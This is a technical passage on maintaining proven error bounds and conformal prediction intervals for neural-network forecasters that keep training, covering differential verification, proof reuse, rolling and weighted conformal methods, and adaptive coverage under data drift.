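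VeryDiff did well against general verifiers on networks that had neurons removed but were not trained further. It proved 150 aircraft properties, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, and 352 digit properties, compared with 175. These runs used the 2024 version of α,β-CROWN on a single processor core, and general verifiers have improved a lot since then. α,β-CROWN was better at finding violations on the digit networks, which matters if the operator wants to detect a bad update quickly.

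Regression is easier than classification here, because a difference of 0.04 between the two models' outputs reduces the margin by exactly 0.04. In classification, knowing that the scores differ only slightly doesn't help if the top two may be almost equal, since even a tiny change could then swap them. When VeryDiff checked whether two classifiers always choose the same label, tracking the difference between them made it slightly slower, and it proved slightly fewer properties.

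In tests on rice grain classifiers, the median speedup from difference tracking was more than 100-fold when the two networks' weight matrices were close, but it shrank as the matrices diverged. The speedup was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. Proving a limit on the difference between two networks is as hard in the worst case as verifying a single network, so no method is guaranteed to be quick.

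All of this requires the new network to have started from the old one. Two load forecasters trained separately from random starting weights may make similar forecasts, but neuron 17 in one does not correspond to neuron 17 in the other. Lock-step limits on their difference would probably be no tighter than those from subtracting their separate output ranges. An operator who wants to use differential verification should therefore fine-tune last month's model rather than train a new one from scratch, and weigh the benefit against any loss of accuracy.

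Deployment can change a network's output further, because many devices store both its weights and its intermediate values as small integers. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff account only for the rounding of the weights. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) bounds the total effect of rounding both. In its small example, rounding the weights alone changes the output by up to 0.044, and rounding everything changes it by up to 0.067. The tool first tries lock-step limits and, if those are too loose, uses an exact solver. An operator who trains in full precision and deploys in 8 bits has to include the rounding difference in $d$.

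According to Teuber and colleagues, none of the available tools for comparing networks comes with a principled argument that its results hold despite floating-point rounding errors. ReluDiff rounds its bounds outward, which covers rounding errors in the verifier but not those in the deployed network.

### Two inputs instead of two networks

Differential zonotopes can also compare two runs of the same network on slightly different inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use them to prove that a classifier never gives different labels with high confidence to two nearby inputs anywhere in its input space.

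The difficulty is to describe two inputs that are free to vary over the whole space but must stay close together. For inputs from 0 to 1 that differ by at most 0.1, the method writes

$$x = 0.5+0.45s+0.05t, \qquad y = 0.5+0.45s+0.05u,$$

where $s$, $t$ and $u$ each lie between −1 and 1. The shared unknown $s$ moves both inputs together, and $t$ and $u$ let them separate by up to 0.1. Earlier verifiers for this property handled about 15 neurons. The new tool handled networks with one layer of 500 or six layers of 50.

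Athavale and colleagues' method considers only one set of weights, so it doesn't check an update. It could tighten the covering argument for regression by bounding how much the output changes between a sample and its neighbours. They tested it only on classifiers, so nobody has yet shown how tight the regression bound would be.

### Many updates in a row

Several small updates can together exceed the margin. If the example network's output weights move by (0.02, −0.02) three times, they end at (1.06, −0.56). Each update changes the output by at most 0.02, and lock-step intervals prove a limit of 0.04, which is less than the original margin of 0.05. But the largest error rises from 0.25 to 0.27, then 0.29, then 0.31, so the third update breaks the bound. An operator who compared each version only with the previous one, using the same margin each time, would have approved all three.

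Adding up the successive limits is sound but can give a looser bound than necessary. Suppose the second update exactly reverses the first, returning the weights to (1, −0.5) and making the network identical to the certified one. The two limits still add up to 0.08, so the proved bound is now 0.33 and the operator would have to reject the network. Comparing the latest version directly with the first gives a difference of zero.

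In real training, successive updates partly reverse one another, as with seasonal data, and partly keep going in one direction. A direct comparison between two versions counts only the net change in each weight, so it makes sense to keep the weights of the last fully verified version and compare every new version with that one.

The direct limit is sometimes the looser of the two. When the weights have moved a long way, lock-step methods have to approximate more neurons over wider ranges, and several small comparisons might then give a tighter limit than one large one. Both limits are valid, so the operator can compute both and use the smaller.

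Eventually the accumulated difference will use up the margin, and only a full verification can then recover the margin lost to approximation. In the example, the sum after two updates in the same direction is 0.33, which exceeds the limit of 0.30. A fresh proof would show that the true bound is 0.29. The second version can then serve as the new starting point, but its margin is only 0.01, so it would also be worth asking whether training should continue in that direction.

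### Reusing the old proof

Rerunning the old proof on the new weights can find the new error itself, whereas a difference bound can only be added to the old error. The rerun also reuses the saved splits, and finding those takes most of the time in a first proof. In the example, the saved split divides [0, 2] at $x=1$. With the new weights, the error is $0.27x$ on the left and $0.52-0.25x$ on the right, so the verifier needs only two short calculations to find the exact maximum, 0.27.

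Wei and Liu built their online verification method around this idea, for networks that keep learning while in use. It has three parts:

- The verifier keeps the final pieces from the previous branch-and-bound run and checks those first. It splits again only if the limits have become noticeably looser.
- It replaces each weight with a small interval and computes output limits that hold for every setting inside. As long as later updates stay within these intervals, the old result stands and there is nothing to compute.
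- If only the last layer has changed, the verifier starts from the saved limits on the values entering that layer.

The intervals are weight boxes, as in an earlier section, but they don't restrict training. If an update moves the weights outside them, the verifier builds new intervals around the current weights. It can do this in the background while the old intervals are still valid. Wider intervals last longer but give looser bounds. Wei and Liu found that a width of five times the largest weight change in a single update worked well.

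The main test uses a regression network that predicts a person's next three velocities from the last three. It has nine inputs and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. After each of 100 training steps, the verifier checked whether the predicted velocities and accelerations stayed within set limits. The table gives the average time per check.

| What the verifier reuses | All weights change | Only the last layer changes |
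|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.55 s | 11.40 s |
| Pieces | 3.90 s | 3.94 s |
| Pieces and weight intervals | 0.43 s | 0.38 s |
| Pieces and unchanged layers | – | 0.47 s |
| All three | – | 0.12 s |

The often-quoted speedup of 100 times therefore applies to updates of the last layer. When all the weights change, the speedup is about 27 times, which is still very useful for a system that has to answer within a second.

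In the experiment, the verifier settled only about 93% or 94% of the input region, estimated by random sampling, even in the slow version that reused nothing. So none of the runs proved the property for every input. The property was also a range for the network's output rather than a bound on its error. Adding the reference to the network, as in the first proof, would turn it into an error bound but make the problem harder.

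The updates were also tiny, each a single training step that moved no weight by much more than 0.0005. The weight intervals were less effective when the weights changed faster. A month of training involves thousands of steps, so the weights would probably end up outside any interval narrow enough to be useful, though the saved pieces might still help.

Reusing earlier results can also save time when the network stays the same and the input region changes. If the operator extends the example's region from [0, 2] to [0, 2.5], the proof for the piece from 0 to 1 still holds and only the other piece needs a new calculation. When Wei and Liu gradually moved one limit on the velocity predictor's inputs, reuse cut the average check time from 11.2 seconds to 1.4 with no loss of coverage.

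Whether a saved split still fits the updated model depends on how the verifier made it. Suppose an update moves the second neuron's constant from −1 to −0.9. The bend in the output is now at $x=0.9$, but the saved split is still at $x=1$, so the second neuron has become unstable on the left-hand piece. Bounds computed with this split are still sound, but looser. A verifier that had split on whether the neuron is on or off could reuse that split unchanged, because the dividing point moves with the weights.

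### Transferring proofs between networks

In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) reuse a different part of the proof. Their templates are regions of possible values at a middle layer. The verifier proves once that every value in a template leads to an acceptable output. It can then skip the remaining layers whenever the values from an input region fall inside the template.

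In the example, a template might cover outputs from 0 to 2 for the first neuron and from 0 to 1 for the second. If the model's output must stay below 2.1, the old weights satisfy this everywhere in the template, because the largest possible output is 2. With the new weights the largest is 2.04, so the template still works. This single check is enough for every input region that relied on the template, provided the region's hidden values still fit inside it.

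Ugare and colleagues changed their networks by pruning them and by storing the weights at lower precision. Transferring the templates made verification up to 4.1 times faster. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the whole tree of splits from a branch-and-bound proof. It drops splits that achieved little in the old proof and prefers the kinds that achieved a lot. This made verification on average 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for the aircraft networks. These speedups are much smaller than Wei and Liu's, but the underlying verifier was complete, so given enough time it would settle the whole region rather than most of it. The tests again used classifiers, mainly with weights stored at lower precision, and provide little evidence about continued training. Since the method works on any property of the output,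 it should carry over to regression bounds, though the speedups may not.

Some methods with similar names, including one from March 2026 on learned conflicts, reuse work between different questions about one fixed network. A conflict is a combination of neuron states that can't occur. In the example network, the second neuron can't be on while the first is off, because that would need an input of at least 1 and at most 0. Once a verifier has learned this, it can skip the combination in every later question about the same network and region. But an update to the network can make the combination possible. If the first neuron's constant changed from 0 to −1.2, that neuron would be off for every input below 1.2, and the combination would occur between 1 and 1.2. A verifier that reused the conflict without checking it would skip those inputs and might declare a false bound proved.

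Old splits are safer to reuse than old conflicts, because a split divides the problem into cases that together cover everything, and a bad one only slows the check. A conflict rules out a case, so it needs a new proof for the new weights before it can be reused.

A study of proof sharing from August 2026 found that its success varies widely and attributed the variation to the number of unstable neurons. The study's average speedup over the earlier template method was a factor of 1.13, which may be too small to justify the effort of adopting the new method. For updated networks, the explanation is more useful than the speedup. The verifier has to approximate at unstable neurons, both in a template and in a difference between two networks, so an update that makes many more neurons unstable is likely to make every shortcut in this section fail. An operator can count the unstable neurons in one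 pass before deciding which method to try.

### An order for the checks

Before trying to prove that the updated model meets its error bound, it is worth searching quickly for an input that breaks the bound, because one such input rules out a proof. If the search finds none, it makes sense to start with the fastest checks, which are also the loosest, and stop at the first success. The old version stays in service during this process.

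1. **Try the saved margin.** Multiply the size of each weight change by the largest value that the weight can receive, and add up the results. In the example this gives $0.02\times2+0.02\times1=0.06$, which is more than the margin of 0.05, so the check fails. This simple sum works only for changes to the output layer; for changes elsewhere, the operator can check whether the new weights lie inside a certified weight box.
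2. **Bound the difference** from the last fully verified version. In the example, lock-step intervals give 0.04, because they take account of the opposite signs of the two changes. The new bound is 0.29, within the tolerance of 0.3, and the operator can stop here.
3. **Reuse the old proof.** Keep the saved splits and recompute the limits with the new weights. In the example this would prove 0.27 and leave more room for the next update.
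4. **Run a full verification** with a fixed time limit, preferably with a complete verifier. If the bound holds, save a new record and use this version as the starting point for later comparisons.
5. **Roll back.** If the verifier finds a violation or runs out of time, keep the old version. The rejected network can go to repair, but the repaired weights are another update and need the same checks.

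An "unknown" result from the full verification doesn't show that the bound is false, but an operator who has promised a proved bound has to treat it as a failure. Otherwise, the updates that are hardest to verify would go into service without a proof.

Rolling back is also risky if the operator was updating the model because the true answers had changed, since the old network may already be wrong by more than its bound. Until there is a new reference to check against, the operator may have to fall back on a simpler forecast or human judgement.

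## Prediction intervals for a model that keeps training

Most forecasts have no known reference against which to prove a maximum error, but an operator can still give each one a prediction interval with proven coverage. Conformal prediction needs labelled examples to set the width of these intervals. This conflicts with continued training, because the operator will usually want to train the next version of the model on the same examples.

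### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version keeps some labelled examples out of training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a general recipe. For regression it comes down to four steps:

1. Train the network $f$ and freeze its weights.
2. Compute the absolute residual $R_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$ for each of $n$ calibration examples that training did not use.
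3. Sort the residuals and let $q$ be the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input $x$, report the interval $f(x) \pm q$.

Suppose an operator has 19 residuals and wants 90% coverage. Since $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, the interval's half-width is the 18th smallest residual. If that residual is 0.30, the interval for a forecast of 5.20 runs from 4.90 to 5.50.

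The frozen network has trained on neither the 19 calibration examples nor the new case, so if the data are exchangeable, the new residual is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 residuals are sorted. The interval contains the true answer whenever the new residual is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. In general, with $n$ calibration examples, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no residuals are tied, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

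Higher coverage requires more residuals. For 99% coverage, the formula uses the 20th smallest residual, but there are only 19, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. The operator would need at least 99 residuals to get a finite interval.

### The luck of one calibration set

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases, but the operator has only one set. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the true coverage from one set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $m$ and $n-m+1$, where $m$ is the rank of the residual used. For the 19 residuals, the parameters are 18 and 2. The mean is 90%, but there is a 42% chance that the true coverage is below 90% and an 8% chance that it is below 80%. More residuals narrow the spread, and *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured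 constraints* (2024) recommends 1,000 as a rule of thumb, finding that about 96% of the distribution then lies between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

All forecasts from one model depend on the same calibration set, so an unrepresentative set affects every one of them. Balinsky and Balinsky (2025), in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?*, therefore add a correction for operators who use one set many times. They replace $q$ with $(\bar R+t)/\alpha$, where $\bar R$ is the average score and $t$ is an allowance for sampling error. This works with high probability, but the limit can be very loose. If residuals lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.1, then $t=0.02$ and $\alpha=0.1$ give a limit of 1.2, which is larger than any possible residual. They tested the correction on image classification.

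The Beta distribution gives a tighter correction. With 1,000 residuals, an operator can use the 917th smallest instead of the 901st. There is then more than 95% confidence that the true coverage is at least 90%, for any number of forecasts, as long as the weights stay the same.

### When calibration examples become training data

Suppose the operator now trains the network on the 19 calibration examples and recomputes their residuals with the new weights. Training has halved those residuals, so the 18th smallest is 0.15, but errors on new cases are as large as before. If those errors follow a normal distribution, the interval $f(x) \pm 0.15$ covers only about 59% of new cases. The rank argument no longer applies, because training used the answers for the 19 calibration examples but not the answer for the new case.

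If the network memorises the 19 answers, all the residuals are zero and the interval shrinks to a point, which almost never contains the outcome when the labels are noisy. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, prove that coverage can fall to zero in this way for any number of examples. They also expect intervals based on training residuals to give too little coverage in practice.

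Reusing calibration data doesn't always push measured coverage below its target. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) tested a procedure that used the same 1,200 calibration cases at every stage and refitted its predictors between stages. Coverage was 0.910, 0.865 and 0.820, slightly above the targets of 0.909, 0.864 and 0.818, although no theorem applied to the procedure. The reuse was mild, however, because the predictors never trained on the calibration cases, which influenced the refitting only through the thresholds they had set.

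Barber and colleagues give a condition under which training residuals can safely be used. Suppose that leaving one example out of training changes the prediction by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\nu$, whether the prediction is for that example or for a new one. Then adding $2\epsilon$ to $q$ gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha-4\sqrt{\nu}$, which is 86% when $\nu=0.0001$ and $\alpha=0.1$. However, $\epsilon$ and $\nu$ cannot be determined from a single training run, and a network that memorises its data has a large $\epsilon$.

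Differential verification can preserve the old calibration. Suppose a verifier has proved that the update moves no prediction by more than $d$. Whenever the true answer lies within $q$ of the old prediction, it lies within $q+d$ of the new one. With $q=0.30$ and $d=0.04$, the interval $f_{\text{new}}(x)\pm 0.34$ therefore has at least the coverage of the old interval. This holds even if the new network has trained on the calibration examples, because $q$ comes from the old network, which had not trained on them. The drawback is that the intervals can only get wider, even when the update improves the forecasts.

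### Fresh labels after every update

Without such a proof, the safe procedure is to calibrate again after each update:

1. Choose $\alpha$ before looking at the calibration results.
2. Finish the update, including any choice between candidate versions, and freeze the weights.
3. Collect labelled examples that played no part in the update. A validation month that decided when training stopped doesn't qualify.
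4. Compute the residuals with the new weights, find $q$, and put the model into service.
5. Release the calibration examples for training only when the next update begins, and calibrate that version on newer ones.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* that choosing $\alpha$ after inspecting the data undermines the guarantee. An operator would be doing this by switching from 90% to 80% intervals because the 90% ones looked too wide. Their method allows a late choice and guarantees a limit on the average ratio of the actual miss rate to the chosen one. In regression, its interval extends on each side of the prediction by the sum of the calibration residuals divided by $(n+1)\alpha-1$. With 1,000 normally distributed residuals and $\alpha=0.1$, this interval is about five times as wide as the ordinary one.

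Recalibrating a model after each monthly update, with 1,000 new examples each time, takes 12,000 new labels a year. Electricity meters supply labels for free, but readings from neighbouring hours are similar, so they carry less information than independent examples. For a network that predicts the drag of car designs, each label may require a simulation or a wind-tunnel test.

Calibration also delays the use of new data. If the operator uses March's data to calibrate the model that serves in April, that model can train only on data up to February. The operator could instead set aside a random part of each month's data for calibration, but that leaves less data for training.

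### Scoring each example before training on it

Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, calibrate without setting data aside. When a labelled example arrives, the operator records the current model's residual on it for calibration before training the model on it. Each residual therefore comes from a model that had not yet trained on that example.

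Let $f_i$ be the model just before it trains on example $i$, and let $R_i=|y_i-f_i(x_i)|$. After $n$ examples, the prediction set for a new input $x$ is

$$C_n(x)=\Big\{y:\ \#\{i\le n:\ |y-f_i(x)|>R_i\}<(1-\alpha)(n+1)\Big\},$$

where # means "the number of". Each past example contributes an interval $f_i(x)\pm R_i$, and a candidate answer $y$ belongs to the set if it lies outside fewer than $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of these intervals. With 19 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the limit is 18, so $y$ must lie inside at least two of the 19. If the model never changed, the result would be exactly the split conformal interval.

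When the versions disagree strongly, the set can have gaps. The operator can fill them by reporting the whole interval from the set's lowest value to its highest, which cannot lower coverage.

For exchangeable data, the coverage is at least $1-2\alpha$ under any updating rule in which each model depends only on earlier examples. An update may take one gradient step or replace the whole network. With $\alpha=0.1$ the guarantee is 80%, so an operator who has promised 90% must set $\alpha=0.05$ and accept wider intervals.

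The proof is short when the data are independent and no residuals are tied. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a fresh example would have a larger residual than example $i$ under the model $f_i$. That model depends on neither example, so $p_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the different $p_i$ are independent of one another. With 19 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the argument continues as follows:

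1. The set misses the true answer only if the new example has the larger residual in at least 18 of the 19 comparisons.
2. Take the three comparisons with the smallest $p_i$. At most one of the 19 comparisons can go the other way, so the new example must have the larger residual in at least two of these three.
3. The three smallest of 19 such random numbers average 1/20, 2/20 and 3/20. The expected number of larger residuals among the three is therefore 0.3.
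4. A count that averages 0.3 can reach 2 with a probability of at most 0.3/2, or 0.15. This is Markov's inequality.

The coverage is therefore at least 85%. In general the bound is $1-2\alpha+1/(n+1)$, which approaches $1-2\alpha$ as the number of examples grows. Cheng and colleagues reach the same bound for exchangeable data that are not independent, though they need a different argument.

### Can the factor of two be removed?

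In general, 90% coverage can't be guaranteed when the model keeps training, as Cheng and colleagues show with an artificial updating rule. Suppose each example is a number $z$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. At odd steps, the score, which replaces the residual, is $z$ itself. At even steps, the score is also $z$ below 0.82, but the order is reversed above that, so 0.82 scores 1 and 1 scores 0.82. Either rule alone would give 90% coverage in the long run. When they alternate, any new $z$ above 0.82, scored by each past step's rule, exceeds about 91% of the past scores. This is over the 90% limit, so the prediction set leaves out all of these values and coverage is only 82%. Moving the turning point toward 0.80 brings coverage as close to 80% as desired.

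The two scores in this example never agree on which cases are hardest. Coverage returns to nearly $1-\alpha$ if the models settle down. To measure this, draw two random examples and record which one has the larger residual. Suppose that, from example $m$ onward, the models disagree with one fixed reference model about this in a fraction $\nu$ of cases, on average. For independent data, the coverage is then at least

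$$1-\alpha\,\frac{n+1}{n-m+2}-2\sqrt{\nu}.$$

With 40,000 examples, $m=1{,}000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\nu=0.0001$, the formula gives 87.7%. It improves on the general 80% only if $\nu$ is below about 0.0024, meaning disagreement on fewer than roughly one pair in 420. A network that an operator keeps updating because conditions change may never become that stable.

### Tests of the rolling method

Cheng and colleagues' main regression test used linear least squares with 200 inputs. They ran 100 simulated streams of 40,000 examples each, refitting the model as each example arrived. Coverage at the end of the streams was very close to the chosen level, even though least squares is very unstable when the number of examples is near the number of weights, as it was around example 200.

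They also compared the method with split conformal prediction on 400 streams of 5,000 examples. In one setting, the split method trained on the first 1,000 examples and calibrated on the rest, while the rolling method kept training and calibrated only on examples after the first 1,000. In the other, the split method always trained on the first half of the data, and the rolling method used everything from the start. Coverage was similar for both methods, and the rolling intervals narrowed as data accumulated.

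In theory, the gain in the first setting should be modest. Under the standard formula for least squares, a model trained on 1,000 examples has a typical error about 12% above the noise level. The rolling method's models average about 4% above it, so the method's intervals should be roughly 7% narrower. The gain would be larger where extra training data improve the model more.

In the neural network test, a small convolutional network was trained to classify 60,000 handwritten digits, one at a time in a single pass. Its coverage on 1,000 held-out digits was reasonable throughout. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single training run, so it doesn't fully test a guarantee that averages over many possible runs. They did not test the method on a neural network for regression.

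### The guarantee for the data in hand

As with split conformal prediction, an operator may care more about the coverage of the intervals already built than about an average over possible data streams. For independent data, Cheng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the stream, the chance of missing the next answer is at most

$$2\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2(n+1)}}.$$

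For $\alpha=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $n+1=40{,}000$, the square root is $\sqrt{5.99/400}\approx0.12$, so the limit on the miss rate is about 0.32. The operator can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 68%. Halving the extra 0.12 would take four times as many examples. With the same values, a version of the bound that holds at every point in the stream at once allows a miss rate of about 0.55.

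Split conformal prediction does much better on this measure. If the operator trained on half of the 40,000 examples and calibrated on the other half, the corresponding miss rate would be below 0.104. Judging by the least squares test, the rolling method probably does far better in practice than its bound guarantees. But an operator who has to state a guarantee in advance should prefer the split method when labels are plentiful.

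### Storing every past model

Cheng and colleagues describe their method as computationally lean, and it does avoid retraining. But its formula requires computing $f_i(x)$ for every past model at each new input. This is easy for linear regression with 200 weights, since 40,000 versions take up about 64 megabytes. For a network with a million weights, 40,000 versions at about 4 megabytes each would take up 160 gigabytes, and each forecast would require running all of them.

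Updating the model less often avoids most of this storage and computation. The theorem allows any updating rule, including one that updates the model only once a month. Hourly data produce 40,000 examples in about 55 months, so a model updated monthly would need only 55 stored versions, which take up 220 megabytes, and 55 runs per forecast.

Freezing most of the network also helps. If only a linear output layer with 100 inputs keeps training, the operator can store the frozen part once, plus about 100 numbers for each version. A forecast then requires running the frozen part once and computing a short sum for each version.

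The operator can also leave the first examples out of the comparison, as Cheng and colleagues did in one setting. The early models are usually poor, so their intervals are wide and can widen the final set. The starting point should not depend on the later residuals.

### Approximate full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction also trains on all the data. It takes a candidate answer $y$ for the new input $x$, adds the pair to the training set and retrains the network. It keeps $y$ if the pair's residual isn't unusually large compared with the others, and repeats this for every other candidate. Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$, but 1,000 forecasts with 100 candidates each would require 100,000 training runs.

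Tailor and colleagues train once and estimate what retraining would have done. They treat the network as linear in its weights near the trained values, so that adding the pair $(x,y)$ changes the residuals to approximately

$$\text{new example: } \frac{y-f(x)}{1+h}, \qquad \text{example } i\text{: } y_i-f(x_i)-\frac{h_i}{1+h}\,\big(y-f(x)\big).$$

$h$ measures how strongly training on the new example would pull the prediction toward $y$, and $h_i$ measures how much this training would affect the prediction for example $i$. If $h=0.5$, a candidate 0.6 above the prediction would have a residual of 0.4 after retraining. Each residual is linear in $y$, so solving simple equations gives the ends of the interval without trying candidates one by one.

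The approximation removes the formal guarantee. On 45,730 protein measurements, intervals meant to cover 90% of cases covered 87.5%, and those meant to cover 95% covered 93.0%. The method worked well on small datasets. For 308 yacht measurements, its 90% intervals were 1.59 wide on average, compared with 2.55 for split conformal prediction, and their coverage differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain. The exact calculation also requires inverting a matrix, and the computation needed grows with the cube of the number of weights, so large networks need further approximations.

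A variant restores the guarantee by splitting the data. It trains the network on one part, then fits the linear version to the other part and applies full conformal prediction, which is exact for a linear model. On the protein data, coverage was 89.8%. Compared with those of ordinary split conformal prediction, the intervals were about 3% narrower on the protein data and 23% wider on a set of 506 Boston house prices.

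This variant also suits continual learning better than full conformal prediction, which assumes that training treats all examples alike, whatever their order. But a network updated month by month usually fits the latest month best. In the variant, only the final linear fit has to treat examples alike, so the network can have any training history as long as it was not trained on the examples used for that fit.

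The same assumption rules out two other methods that Barber and colleagues analyse. The jackknife+ trains one extra network for each example, leaving that example out. CV+ leaves out groups of examples instead, so it needs fewer networks. The table compares the methods for 1,000 labelled examples, $\alpha=0.1$ and, for full conformal prediction, 100 candidate answers per forecast.

| Method | Sets data aside | Guaranteed average coverage | Training runs | Works with any order of updates |
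|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | yes | 90% | 1 | yes |
| Full | no | 90% | 100 per forecast | no |
| Approximate full | no | none | 1 | no |
| Approximate full, split variant | yes | 90% | 1, plus a linear fit | yes |
| Jackknife+ | no | 80% | 1,000 | no |
| CV+ with 10 groups | no | 78% | 10 | no |
| Rolling | no | 80% | the normal updates | yes |

*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) adds that full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ give no guarantee for the particular training data used unless the training algorithm is stable. All the guarantees in the table also assume exchangeable data.

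### Individual inputs and large misses

Prediction intervals can meet an average coverage guarantee and still fail on every input of a certain kind. Suppose 5% of days are holidays and a load forecaster's intervals miss the outcome on all of them. If the intervals cover 94.7% of ordinary days, overall coverage is still 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explains that when inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must produce prediction sets too wide to be useful. This is because an exact input, such as a temperature of 17.3482 degrees, may never occur twice, so the data contain no other outcomes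 for it.

An operator can get a guarantee for each of a few groups by calibrating each group separately. Guaranteeing 90% coverage on holidays requires at least nine holiday residuals, and with only nine, the interval has to use the largest. Collecting them could take a year after every update.

The width can also vary with the input. Conformalised quantile regression trains a network to predict a low and a high value for the outcome, then moves both by an amount set on calibration data. On a Facebook dataset with 81,311 examples, Tailor and colleagues found that this method's 99% intervals were 31 wide on average, compared with 153 for ordinary split conformal prediction. Both methods achieved the guaranteed coverage. Coverage is still guaranteed only on average, but the intervals are wider where the network predicts more uncertainty.

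The example with 19 residuals also shows why coverage doesn't limit the size of a miss. The interval depends only on the 18th smallest residual, 0.30. If the largest residual rose from 0.35 to 350, the interval would stay the same. To limit the misses, the operator needs a separate bound on the largest error. If a verifier has proved that the error never exceeds 0.40 in the region, an outcome there can lie at most 0.10 outside the interval. A load forecaster has no such proof but can sometimes use physical limits. When a cable can carry at most 10 megawatts and the interval runs from 6 to 8, demand can exceed the upper end by at most 2 megawatts.

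## Keeping coverage and raising alarms when the data change

Those coverage guarantees lapse when the data drift. What an operator can still promise then depends on what has changed.

Virtual drift, which statisticians call covariate shift, changes only the model's inputs, as an unusually cold winter does for a load forecaster. Real drift, or concept shift, changes the relation between input and outcome. For example, if households install heat pumps, demand at −5 °C rises.

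| Guarantee | Only the inputs change | The relation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Output range over a region | holds inside the region | holds inside the region |
| Largest error against a reference | holds inside the region | lapses where the reference is wrong |
| Mean loss | lapses | lapses |
| Coverage with a fixed width | lapses, but reweighting can restore it | lapses |
| Long-run coverage with an adjusted width | holds | holds |

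Real changes often mix the two. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give a medical example in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Flu season changes how common a disease is, and mutations and new vaccines can change its symptoms. They also point out that nobody can verify the assumption that only one thing has changed.

### Reweighting when only the inputs change

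Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives more weight to old residuals from the kinds of input that have become more common. The weight $w(x)$ is the ratio of how often input $x$ occurs now to how often it occurred in the calibration data. The half-width for a new input $x$ is the smallest $q$ with

$$\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q} w(x_i)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)\Big).$$

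If all weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

In an example with 1,000 calibration residuals, 900 come from mild hours and are all below 0.20, and 100 come from cold hours and run from 0.21 to 1.20 in steps of 0.01. For 90% coverage, the ordinary method sets the interval's half-width to the 901st smallest residual, which is 0.21. If half of all hours are now cold, this interval covers the mild hours and almost none of the cold ones, so coverage drops to about 50%. Weighting each residual by its group's new share of hours divided by its share in the calibration data gives cold hours a weight of 5 and mild hours a weight of 0.56. The half-width then becomes 1.01, which restores 90% coverage. The weighted estimate is less precise because 100 cold hours now carry half the total weight. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted examples give about as much precision as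 360 equally weighted ones.

An operator rarely knows the weights but can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, stress that the weights must be known or very accurately estimated, and that the relation between input and outcome must not have changed. Estimation is hardest when the inputs have many dimensions. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) addresses this case. Weighting does not help with inputs that have no counterpart in the calibration data.

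There is some good evidence for reweighting with regression networks. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, trained a network on data from a US survey of medical spending and then shifted the inputs toward cases that were easier to predict. After the shift, ordinary 90% intervals covered more than 90% of outcomes, while the reweighted intervals became narrower and kept coverage at 90%. The network did not change during the test.

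### Adjusting the width after every outcome

If the relation may also change, an operator can correct the intervals using their own record of hits and misses. Gibbs and Candès call their method adaptive conformal inference, or ACI. It builds each interval with a working miss rate $\alpha_t$ in place of the target $\alpha$, and updates it once the outcome is known:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

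Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next interval. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

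The right-hand side is small because $\alpha_t$ can't go far. When it falls below 0, the method issues an infinitely wide interval, which can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises. When it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so $\alpha_t$ falls. No step is larger than $\gamma$, so $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\Big|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

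Starting from $\alpha_1=0.1$, the gap can be as large as 0.091 after 1,000 steps and 0.0091 after 10,000. The share of misses after 1,000 steps can exceed the target by at most 0.011, because $\alpha_{T+1}$ can't be lower than −0.01. It can fall short of the target by up to 0.091, in which case the intervals were wider than necessary.

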